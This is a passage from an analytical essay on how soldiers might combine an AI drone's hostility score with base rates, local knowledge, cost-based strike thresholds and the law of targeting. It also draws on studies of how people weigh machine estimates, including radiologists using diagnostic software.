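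A base rate taken from an old report should account for the chance that conditions have changed. Suppose half the groups on the trail were hostile last month, when fighters were camped nearby, but only 1 in 20 is hostile when the camp is empty. If there is a one-in-four chance that the fighters are still there, the base rate is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 5, or about 16 percent. Video evidence with a factor of 1.44 raises that to 22 percent.

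Vague information is weak evidence even when it is true, because it fits too many people. In one of the reports that Keller and Katsikopoulos studied, troops near Kandahar fired on a white Toyota Corolla that had approached too fast and ignored several warnings to stop, wounding two people, one of them a child. The report mentions recent intelligence about a possible suicide bomb in a Toyota Corolla. Suppose 40 percent of harmless cars in the district were Corollas. Even if an attacker was certain to drive one, seeing a Corolla would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. If the intelligence was only 50 percent likely to be right, the ratio would be 1.75. The intelligence also made it more likely that an attacker was in the area, but that raised the chance for every car on the road.

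Stereotypes usually come from looking at only half of the ratio. A soldier may know that 90 percent of hostile groups consist entirely of men. If 85 percent of harmless groups on the trail do too, the ratio is 1.06, and the fact moves the score only from 59 to 60 percent. Such thinking can endanger civilians. At one point in the Iraq war, coalition forces killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day at checkpoints, according to Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarises his analysis of 154 declassified incident reports, which found that feelings and racial assumptions influenced decisions to use lethal force alongside the formal rules. If soldiers with the same assumptions labelled the training videos, the software will have learned the stereotype from their labels. A soldier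 whose suspicion matches a high score may then take the agreement as confirmation, although both come from the same prejudice.

### Arithmetic on a patrol

A soldier with three strangers a few minutes away has little time to multiply odds, because he must warn the platoon, find cover and keep watching the flanks. He also lacks the data for the calculation. Nobody has counted how often hostile groups walk to market in this valley, so his "four times likelier" is a guess, and the precise-looking result of 26 percent could make that guess seem more reliable than it is.

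Keller and Katsikopoulos show how hard it would be to replace such guesses with data. The NATO-led troops' main cue was whether a driver obeyed signals to slow down, stop or move aside. Estimating that cue's likelihood ratio requires knowing how often attackers and harmless drivers disobey. But soldiers wrote no report when a driver obeyed at once, and the reports of the seven suicide attacks don't record what cues the attackers gave. A statistical model fitted to the harmless incidents alone would classify every vehicle as harmless, and adding the seven attacks would make it classify every car with a lone occupant as hostile.

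They recommend simple rules in place of probabilities. Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* reports that their rule for approaching vehicles consists of three questions. It is a fast and frugal tree, meaning that every question has at least one answer that leads directly to a decision. Evidence from other fields suggests that such rules sacrifice little accuracy. In a comparison on 30 data sets, many of them medical, the best statistical model was right 82 percent of the time and the best simple rule 78 percent when both had plenty of examples to learn from. With few examples, the figures were 76 and 75 percent. Another comparison used small samples and included naive Bayes, which multiplies likelihood ratios as if all cues were independent, much as the soldier would. Rules that consult cues in order of importance beat it by more than five points on average.

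These results are a good reason not to multiply a long string of shaky cues. They are less persuasive against adjusting a score for one or two things the soldier knows well, because he needs only the direction and rough size of the change. If the true ratio for the market is a third or a fifth instead of a quarter, the answer is 32 or 22 percent instead of 26. Whether that spread matters depends on how high a chance his next step requires. He could learn the rough effects from a small table before the patrol:

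| How much likelier the cue is in one kind of group | From 59%, cue points to harmless | From 59%, cue points to hostile | From 7%, cue points to harmless | From 7%, cue points to hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 42% | 74% | 4% | 13% |
| Four times | 26% | 85% | 2% | 23% |
| Ten times | 13% | 94% | 1% | 43% |

If the starting probability is 7 percent, even a cue ten times likelier among hostile groups leaves the chance that a group is hostile below one half. An error in the base rate can therefore matter more than anything the soldier notices on the trail, and few people would guess that they should divide by 19. Developers or intelligence staff should make that correction before the patrol sets out, so that the soldier can use the few minutes he has left on the cues that only he can see. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* explains that people tend to stay close to a starting figure,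 so he will probably still move the score too little. It also says that most people grasp odds better than percentages, which is a reason to show him "about three to two" next to the 59.

### Letting the soldier inform the machine

The tablet could do the multiplication itself if the soldier had a way to enter what he knows. In the design that requires least of him, he would enter only a verdict. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) describe a way to use such verdicts in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They multiply the software's calibrated probability for each label by how often the person gives his answer when that label is the true one, and then rescale. If a soldier calls 80 percent of hostile groups hostile, and 20 percent of harmless ones, pressing "hostile" would raise a score of 59 percent to 85, and pressing "harmless"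 would lower it to 26. He would not have to estimate a likelihood ratio, because the software would calculate it from his past record.

Kerrigan and his co-authors tested this on two collections of everyday pictures that online workers had labelled. On one, people made errors in 4.6 percent of cases and the software in 6.1 percent, but combining their answers reduced errors to 2.9 percent. On the other, whose pictures were deliberately distorted, the figures were 10.0, 11.1 and 6.6 percent. As few as ten pictures with known answers were enough to set the method up. For the soldier, the known answers would have to come from exercises, since armies rarely learn who the people on a trail were. The method also assumes that, for any given kind of group, his mistakes are unrelated to the software's. He would have to enter his verdict before he saw the score, or the score would influence the verdict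 and count twice.

However, a verdict alone doesn't include the reason for it, and the software can't apply it to the next group. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) proposes "tellability", which lets users give a system local facts without retraining it. In the paper's example, a general-purpose program for recognising activities watches a nightclub's camera and keeps reporting shot put and hammer throwing. The user marks both as normal for that camera, and later stages of the system ignore them. This takes seconds, but it hides every alert with those labels. If somebody in the club threw a grenade, the program might well label it "shot put", and nobody downstream would see the alert. Giving a label less weight would be safer than ignoring it. The developers had planned user tests but not yet run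 them, and they designed the tool for the people who set systems up rather than for soldiers on a trail.

The system in the same paper lets users define complicated events from simple ones, such as a roadside bomb as an explosion followed by a siren. A reconnaissance soldier could use a similar tool to enter the market days and the route to town. The software would then apply the market adjustment to every group on that route, including groups watched by a colleague who doesn't know the market days.

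Software can also learn permanently from what people tell it. The War on the Rocks essay calls for a regular channel through which operators tell developers how to weight the factors in a model and what data to train it on, which could take months to affect a score. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes a much faster version, an Army Research Laboratory demonstration in which a drone took in new instructions from a person in flight. The site claims that such a drone could learn at once what its camera images show and add them to its "library" for later missions. A rumour or a prejudice could get into the library just as quickly, so each entry would need a name and a date that somebody can check. And if one soldier has taught the drone how local fighters dress, the next one to use it has to know that, or he will see the clothes on his screen and raise the score from 59 percent to 85,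 even though it already accounts for them.

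## When is a score high enough to act on?

The answer depends on what the soldier wants to do and how bad it would be to do it to the wrong people. Let p be the chance that the group is hostile, after any correction for the base rate and for what the soldier knows. If he calls a strike, there is a chance of 1 − p that it hits harmless people, at a cost W. If he holds fire, there is a chance p that he has left an enemy alone, at a cost M. Multiplying each cost by its chance gives the expected cost of each choice, and striking is the cheaper one when

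(1 − p) × W < p × M

Rearranging this gives a threshold, p*, that p has to exceed:

p* = W / (W + M)

If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed enemy, the threshold p* is 20/21, or 95 percent. A score of 59 percent would justify a strike only if killing three harmless men were less than 1.44 times as bad as letting three hostile ones go. At that score, 41 out of 100 strikes would hit people who weren't hostile.

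The threshold for acting is 50 percent only when a false alarm and a missed threat are equally bad. A score above 50 percent may justify the soldier's belief that the men are a threat, but what he should do also depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. For example, a 10 percent chance of a mine can be reason enough to avoid a path, even though the path is probably clear.

M also depends on what else the platoon can do. If it can hide and let the men pass, leaving an enemy alone may do very little harm. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold is 99 percent. If the platoon is pinned in the open and the ratio drops to 5 to 1, the threshold is 83 percent.

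A closer look needs a much lower score because the drone does little harm if the men turn out to be farmers. If failing to check a hostile group is 20 times as bad as checking a harmless one, the same formula gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 5 percent. The soldier's 59 percent is more than enough to justify taking a closer look, warning the platoon and taking cover.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works out a graded version for identifying aircraft, with five labels from "friend" to "hostile". Generally, only "hostile" leads to an attack. With Ralston's invented costs, an aircraft needs a 90 percent chance of being hostile to get that label. Between 41 and 90 percent, it gets "unknown-assume enemy". The three men would fall in this range, and the label suits them quite well, since the platoon should prepare for them to be enemies without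 shooting at them.

A high threshold misses many enemies. In Ralston's example, where one aircraft in ten is hostile, the system labels only 13 percent of the hostile aircraft "hostile", although another 65 percent get "assume enemy". In return, it gives the "hostile" label to fewer than one friendly aircraft in a thousand. If only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, none reaches the threshold. Even when all four of Ralston's sources indicate an enemy, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is just 73 percent, so never engaging has the lowest expected loss.

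### The value of another look

Suppose the drone flies closer and the software checks the men again, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. In the odds calculation, a flag raises the probability from 59 percent to 93, and an all-clear lowers it to 14. Starting from 59 percent, two flags from independent looks would raise it to 99, while one flag and one all-clear would leave it unchanged.

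Another look is worth having only if it could change what the soldier does. With a threshold of 95 percent, a single look can't lead to a strike because it gets him no higher than 93, though a result of 14 might let the platoon walk on. Two looks can lead to a strike. Count a missed enemy as a cost of 1 and a wrongful strike as 20. Without another look, his better choice is to hold fire, at an expected cost of 0.59. If he looks twice and strikes only after two flags, he will miss 19 percent of hostile groups and hit 1 percent of harmless ones:

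0.59 × 0.19 + 0.41 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.19

The two looks therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.40, or 40 percent of the loss from missing an enemy. They are worth taking as long as the delay and the risk of discovery add less than that.

This assumes that the looks are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. Repeated looks by one sensor are rarely independent. If a hoe on a man's shoulder resembles a rifle in one frame, it will probably resemble a rifle in the next, so 30 frames from one second of video don't count as 30 independent looks.

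Suppose the second look simply repeats the first result three times in four and is a fresh check otherwise. A second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.975 / 0.775, or 1.26, and raises the probability only from 93 to 94 percent. A soldier who treated the two looks as independent would put it at 99 percent and call a strike that his own threshold rules out. Even the 93 percent may be too high, because the same drone produced the original score.

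A different kind of check usually adds more than another of the same kind. As Ralston points out, an observer's ability to recognise an aircraft by eye shouldn't depend on whether its transponder works. Reports on a command network are less independent because they may include an earlier sighting by a similar sensor. In his example, adding three mediocre sources to the original four cuts the share of friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent, at a setting that catches half the hostile ones. The figures are invented and assume the sources are uncorrelated, and Ralston lists partial correlation among the problems still to study. For the soldier, a view from the side, a thermal camera or a radio call about friendly patrols would be better than more video from the same angle.

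Checking with the drone also takes time. If the platoon has halted, the men can come 250 metres closer during a three-minute look. They may also hear a low-flying drone. Fighters could then scatter or set an ambush, and farmers might run, which the software could count as suspicious activity. The platoon can reduce these risks by moving off the trail before the drone goes in.

### What the law requires

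The main treaty on this question is Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that they are. A soldier with a drone in the air and ten minutes to spare would struggle to argue that checking wasn't feasible, so another look may be a legal duty as well as a good idea.

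If Article 50(1) covered every trace of doubt, no score below 100 percent would permit a strike. For *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) went through the negotiating records and found that the delegates never settled how much doubt counts. The delegates rejected an Australian proposal to protect a person until his status was "otherwise established", and one from Belgium and Britain to end the protection once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss argue that armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, and that the law allows it. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt" and adds that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A 41 percent chance that the men are harmless would probably count as substantial doubt.

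The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that the law presumed anyone to be a civilian. The Department of Defense reversed this position in July 2023, in a passage that Schmitt quotes at length in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by military lawyers. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. They may still attack with "some doubt" if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The 2023 wording still appears to be in force, although Human Rights Watch, in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), accuses the department of deliberately weakening the safeguards around it, partly by removing senior military lawyers.

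Several lawyers dislike the new presumption. Nasu and Watts object in Articles of War that the treaty protects people only in cases of doubt, whereas the manual makes civilian status the starting point for everyone. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both groups. Cox, a retired army lawyer, complains, also in Articles of War, that the manual doesn't specify how much information overcomes the presumption.

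The score illustrates Cox's complaint. If 70 percent of groups in the valley were hostile, a score of 59 would mean that the video had made these three men look less suspicious than most, even though a figure above 50 might seem to "indicate" that they are hostile.

In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces turned the law into a rule for troops called positive identification, which Schmitt and Schauss define as "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. They dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, while the legal duty varies with the circumstances. Policy can also make positive identification stricter than the law. In 2013, the White House went further and required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. A score of 59 percent seems too low to count as any kind of certainty. But a president can change a policy more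 easily than a treaty, and CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that Donald Trump has since widened the range of people US forces may target.

Soldiers may also defend themselves against someone they haven't identified. In US rules of engagement, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Both concern what people are doing or about to do. According to The Hill, US Africa Command similarly distinguishes between deliberate airstrikes, which lawyers review in advance, and defensive ones, which are for forces in "imminent danger". Three men walking along a trail a kilometre away haven't attacked anyone, and a 59 percent score doesn't show that they are about to. If they aim rifles at the platoon, the soldier can respond regardless of the score.

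### Could a rule state a percentage?

Schmitt and Schauss come close to the formula for p*. They propose that an attacker may strike a doubtful target when

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

V(effect) is the value of what the attacker wants to achieve, and V(harm) is the value given to the harm if the target turns out to be civilian. P(effect) is the chance that the identification is right, times the chance that the weapon works, times how far a successful hit would bring about the desired effect. P(harm) is the chance that the identification is wrong times the chance that the weapon works. When the target is a person, the weapon's reliability is usually the same in both probabilities and cancels out. If a hit is sure to bring about the effect, what remains is the formula for p*. If a hit does so only half the time, a ratio of 20 to 1 becomes 40 to 1, and the threshold rises from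 95 to 98 percent.

Schmitt and Schauss nevertheless warn against using the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values precisely. They also reject a single threshold for all attacks. The formula's threshold depends on the target's value, so a percentage that was right for a commander directing an assault would be wrong for a man carrying his supplies. Until recently, soldiers also had no percentages to compare with a legal standard. Publishing a threshold could also help the enemy, because fighters who knew it could try to look just harmless enough to stay below it. The 2015 manual rejected a presumption of civilian status partly because fighters might exploit it.

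A legal minimum would be easier to defend than a single threshold for every case. Weighing the harm of missing an enemy against the harm of a wrongful strike does not, on its own, set a minimum. If missing an enemy were 20 times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent, and a soldier could kill men who were 95 percent likely to be harmless. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects this kind of balancing and requires at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on how bad each error would be, with extra weight on the wrong of killing an innocent person.

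One of Haque's examples, which Schmitt and Schauss recount, also involves three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they are about to attack a similar number of people, he needs only to be "reasonably confident", and if they are about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough. In a later book, Haque adds that the evidence must clearly favour combatant status and be strong enough to support any belief at all. A split of 59 to 41 probably fails the first condition. It also fails the second if the software has data on only a handful of similar groups.

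Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil lawsuits, which generally means more likely than not. Corn, another law professor, would use a similar standard for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting, according to Schmitt and Schauss. He would accept less evidence for regular enemy troops and require more for unconventional targets outside areas of active fighting. On these views, 50 percent does matter as a threshold, and the soldier's 59 might pass. That is hard to accept for men on a trail, because many of them would be harmless and the platoon has many other ways to protect itself.

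### Thresholds set by commanders

The law allows a commander to set a threshold score in his unit's orders. He can weigh the two kinds of mistake with a lawyer before the patrol, so that a frightened soldier doesn't have to do so in three minutes. Every soldier in the unit would then apply the same standard, and an investigator could check afterwards whether they had kept to it. Ralston argues that existing rules of engagement already reflect judgements about how harmful errors would be and how many enemies there are, but that these judgements are often hidden. An explicit calculation would expose them and make them quicker to adapt. The commander would still rely largely on his judgement to decide how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

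In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a controller that sets how much checking people must do for each target. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day, far more than analysts could check one by one.

The controller has two inputs, the software's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which he sets with a dial. If both are low, people verify every step. If both are high, the software finds the target, chooses a weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and a person reviews the result before anyone fires. The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. A confidence of 66, for example, counts as half "moderate" and half "high", so a tiny change in confidence doesn't remove a layer of checking. A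 person makes the final decision at every setting. The paper reports no experiment testing whether the design makes targeting faster or safer.

Lowrance and colleagues have good reason to vary the amount of checking, since three men near a village need more of it than a tank in open country. However, their dial combines two kinds of risk tolerance that call for opposite settings. A commander willing to expose his troops to save civilians would want more checking, and one willing to endanger civilians to save his troops would want less. If the dial were replaced with two separate costs, as in the formula for p*, the commander would have to say which mistake he was prepared to accept.

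The confidence input is also a problem. The software estimates how likely it is that an image contains a particular type of target, such as a T-72 tank. If only the enemy has T-72s, identifying one is nearly the same as knowing whose side it is on, but identifying a man with a rifle is not. Raw confidence also may not be calibrated. Even a score calibrated elsewhere could wrongly pass a 95 percent threshold if nobody had corrected it for the local base rate.

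A strict-looking limit can still permit many mistakes if it applies to the wrong quantity. Suppose a commander allows the software to label no more than 1 percent of friendly aircraft "hostile". Where enemies are rare, most of the aircraft labeled "hostile" could still be friendly.

Soldiers can also come to treat a threshold as permission to strike. A soldier ordered to strike above 95 percent may stop checking the target once the tablet shows 96, even though he is still legally bound to verify it if he can. And a commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the threshold, as intelligence officers have alleged happened in the Gaza war.

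These objections are weaker when a threshold is used only to rule out strikes. A commander could order that nobody request a strike on a group scoring below 95 percent, and still require positive identification for every group above it. A badly calibrated score might then pass the limit, but it wouldn't be enough to authorise a strike. A low threshold for a closer look is even easier to justify, because most mistakes would only waste time. But the commander would have to choose one that suits the valley. If most groups of farmers there scored above 5 percent, a platoon that stopped to check every group above that figure might not reach the end of the trail.

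## Do people combine a machine's estimate well with what only they know?

A threshold is only useful if the soldier compares it with a sensible estimate. He could use Bayes' rule to improve on the 59 percent figure, but few people apply it in their heads. The military experiments on what people do instead are small, and the ones described here did not give participants a percentage. The most informative study is from radiology, where doctors received a machine's probabilities along with facts about the patient that the machine did not have.

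### Friend or enemy in a video game

In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) tested how people tell friend from enemy when the signs are unreliable. They worked for Canada's defence research agency and recruited 30 people from its staff and local universities. Each played an infantryman in a modified version of the game Unreal Tournament. The player stood at a fixed spot in a town, saw one figure at a time and had to shoot only the enemies.

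Friends wore Canadian green, carried a C7 rifle and moved away from the player, while enemies wore olive, carried an AK-47 and came towards him. The fourth cue was whether a figure paused for a second or two on its way, although the report's tables are inconsistent about which side paused. The abstract also mentions an identification system, but the players didn't have one.

Every player went through the same ten blocks of 20 figures, half of them enemies. In the first and last blocks, all four cues were correct for every figure. In each of the other eight blocks, two figures on one side had a single cue that belonged to the other side, such as two enemies in Canadian green. Every figure had at least three correct cues, so a player who followed the majority of cues could have identified every figure correctly.

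On average, players shot more than 80 percent of the enemies in every block, but they also shot between 15 and 25 percent of the friends. They shot friends even when the cues never conflicted, so uncertain cues can't explain most of these mistakes. Some players may have fired before they had looked at everything.

Bryant and Smith didn't estimate how much weight players gave each cue, but their significance tests let us roughly reconstruct it. Compared with the average of the first and last blocks, players hit about eight percentage points fewer enemies when two of the ten wore Canadian green, and about seven points fewer when two carried the Canadian rifle. The hit rate hardly changed when two enemies moved away or broke the usual pattern of pauses. Players seem to have judged figures by what they wore and carried, and paid little attention to how they moved, but differences of this size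 could be chance or an effect of the fixed order of the blocks. The hit rate also fell by about seven points in a block where the enemies were the same as usual and only two friends behaved differently.

Bryant and Smith conclude that players adjusted their readiness to shoot when the cues became uncertain. They measure this readiness with c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)], where H is the hit rate, FA is the share of friends shot, and z converts each rate into standard deviations. A player who shoots more at everyone gets a lower c, but Bryant and Smith interpret a lower c as reluctance to shoot. With this corrected, players mostly shot a little less when some enemies looked like friends and a little more when some friends looked like enemies. Players who took every cue at face value would do the same without adjusting their readiness to shoot. Bryant and Smith also report that players remained equally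 good at telling the sides apart, but the test result they print for this is identical to the one for friends shot, which suggests a copying error.

Bryant also studied the rules people follow in such judgements. In two experiments, *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification* (Bryant, 2009) compared "take the best", in which a person goes by the single most reliable cue, with other rules. *Combat Identification Decision Making*, also by Bryant, reports that people can use either simple rules like this or more complex ones, in which several cues together can outweigh a strong one. A soldier who goes by his single best cue will lose the information in his other cues if he follows the 59 percent score, and the information in the score if he ignores it.

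In a companion report, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) gave 24 players either a light on the rifle that turned blue for a friend or a handheld map of friendly positions. With either aid, players shot more enemies and fewer friends than without one. In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the map by ten seconds, and players shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay. The figures' uniforms and weapons were still in plain view, so players could have corrected the old positions by looking, but they often didn't.

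The rifle light can also mislead, because neither a civilian nor a friend whose equipment has failed will trigger it. Suppose that 5 of the 41 points for "not hostile" on the soldier's tablet stand for friendly patrols, and that four in five of those patrols would answer a signal. If the three men don't answer, the chance that they are hostile rises only from 59 percent to 59/96, or 61 percent. A soldier who took the missing answer to mean "enemy" would be overlooking the herders, who account for the other 36 points and can't answer a signal.

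### Radiologists with a score and a patient history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2026) studies a problem much closer to the soldier's. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave a probability for each condition from the image. The radiologists saw the same image and, for some patients, also the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the software never used. This history corresponds to the soldier's local knowledge.

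The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, with the patient's history added, with the software's percentages added, and with both added. For each medical condition, they gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they studied material on the software's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

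The software was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. Statistically combining its percentages with the radiologists' unaided estimates raised the AUROC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the software's lacked. But seeing the percentages did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, though it moved their estimates 18 percent closer to the software's. It also made them about 4 percent slower.

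The patient history reduced the average error by only 4 percent. Part of that gain may come from the study's design, because the five experts had seen the history too. There is also no sign that the history helped radiologists make better use of the percentages.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the software's percentage for a condition was close to zero, and got worse when it was in the middle range, where the soldier's 59 percent would fall. The percentages also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

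To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give each kind of evidence too much or too little weight. In odds, their best-fitting version is roughly

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (likelihood ratio of the machine's score)^0.26

If the two kinds of evidence were independent, each should get full weight, meaning an exponent of 1. The radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the software's about a quarter. The researchers call this automation neglect, which is milder than algorithm aversion because the person still adjusts their estimate somewhat towards the machine's.

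Suppose that half of all groups are hostile, so a score of 95 percent has a likelihood ratio of 19. If what the soldier knows apart from the video puts the chance of hostility at 20 percent, that score should raise it to 83 percent. With the radiologists' weights, he would end up at 39. If he starts at 80 percent and the score is 5, he should fall to 17 percent but would stop at 61, so he would still think the men were probably hostile despite strong evidence that they were not. With the same weights, a score of 59 would move him only from 50 percent to 52.

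*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more recent experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

### Reading the same picture twice

The percentages made some readings worse because the radiologists treated them as fresh evidence, although they came from the X-ray the radiologists had just read. Agarwal and colleagues call this second mistake signal dependence neglect, a broader form of what economists call correlation neglect. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct estimate than before.

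The mistake can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one group in five on the trail is hostile. The soldier watches the drone's video and puts the chance at 60 percent, and then the tablet shows 40. If he has noticed nothing that the software missed, the right answer is 40. But 40 percent is twice the base rate, so it looks like evidence that the men are hostile, with a likelihood ratio of 2.67. If he multiplies his odds of 1.5 by that ratio, he gets 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Even if he gave the machine as little weight as the radiologists did, he would raise his estimate to 65 percent when he should lower it.

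The radiologists did much the same. When the software's figure was between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their estimates on average, whereas a correct calculation would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what treating the percentage as independent would do to them:

| Effect of treating the software's figure as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error |
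|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost nothing, which is why the average showed no benefit.

When the researchers fitted models that allowed for the overlap, the radiologists' weight on the software was still only 0.25 or 0.53, so a sensible discount for the overlap does not fully explain the low weight. Those models also fitted the data worse.

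The reference answers are the opinions of five doctors, so "accurate" here means that a radiologist agreed with those doctors. The main results held when the researchers built the reference answers in other ways, including one that kept only the clear cases.

### Base rates and first impressions

Two other habits could distort the soldier's estimate. The first is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common hostile groups are. In the formula, this is an exponent below 1 on the starting odds. In the valley where 1 group in 20 is hostile, a soldier who applied an exponent of one half would divide the odds of 1.44 by 4.4 instead of 19, and get a 25 percent chance that the group is hostile rather than 7 percent. The radiologists' exponent of 0.88 suggests milder neglect, but it covers their whole judgement of the patient, so it doesn't measure base-rate neglect by itself.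 A soldier on a trail can easily neglect the base rate because it describes the valley, while the video shows three particular men.

Anchoring is the habit of staying too close to a starting figure. The soldier may anchor on the 59 percent, or on his own first guess if he has already decided that the men are farmers. To limit anchoring, Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient in one of their three designs, and percentages from earlier sessions did not seem to affect later readings. Some radiologists in that design saw the software's percentage for a patient before recording any estimate of their own, so anchoring on their own earlier figure can't fully explain why radiologists used the software too little.

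### When a pair beats its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

Some of the 0.23 may come from the method, because the combination was compared with whichever partner scored higher, and chance can inflate the higher score. The results also varied widely between experiments. For a soldier, the comparison with people alone may matter more, because nobody proposes to let the tablet decide by itself whether to strike. Vaccaro and colleagues say this comparison is useful where law or ethics rules out full automation. On average, though, the radiologists didn't achieve even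 this smaller gain over people alone.

The result depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

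*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) examined this kind of self-knowledge in the radiology data. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the software. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain.

A pair also needs something to gain from working together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) attributes to Hemmer and colleagues (2025) the idea that such gains rest on asymmetries of information and capability. One partner may know something the other doesn't, such as the market days, or may make better use of what both can see.

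But knowing something the machine doesn't is not enough if people mishandle the information that both have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who ignore this overlap. In the model, a person and a machine together can outperform either alone only if the machine, as it improves, becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. Even a weak machine helps when the overlap is small, but a large overlap makes a weak machine do more harm than good and narrows the range of machines that are useful to a person.

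An army could check whether its soldiers add anything by taking all the groups that scored about 59 percent in an exercise and seeing whether the soldiers' verdicts still separated the hostile ones from the harmless ones. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a general way to measure the information in one partner's decisions that the other hasn't used. The radiologists would have passed this test, because among patients with the same software percentage, they gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition.

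Long use may change how people combine a machine's estimate with what only they know, but it is hard to tell whether for better or worse. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the software flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Over the same period, each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have had less time to disagree with it. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too crude a measure to show whether their judgment improved.

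Dividing the work might avoid the problem of combining evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would leave most cases to the software alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the software's percentages. In the condition they focused on, radiologists took part in at most about half the cases, mostly without the percentages. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). There is little experimental evidence yet. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and machines separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

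### From a clinic to a patrol

The radiologists had advantages that a soldier lacks. They spent nearly three minutes on each patient, with no time limit and no danger to themselves. Doctors and laboratories had recorded their extra information, whereas a soldier's extra information may come from a villager with a grudge. If the radiologists still counted the same image twice, once in their own reading and once in the software's estimate, a soldier under pressure seems unlikely to do better with a video that the software has also analyzed.

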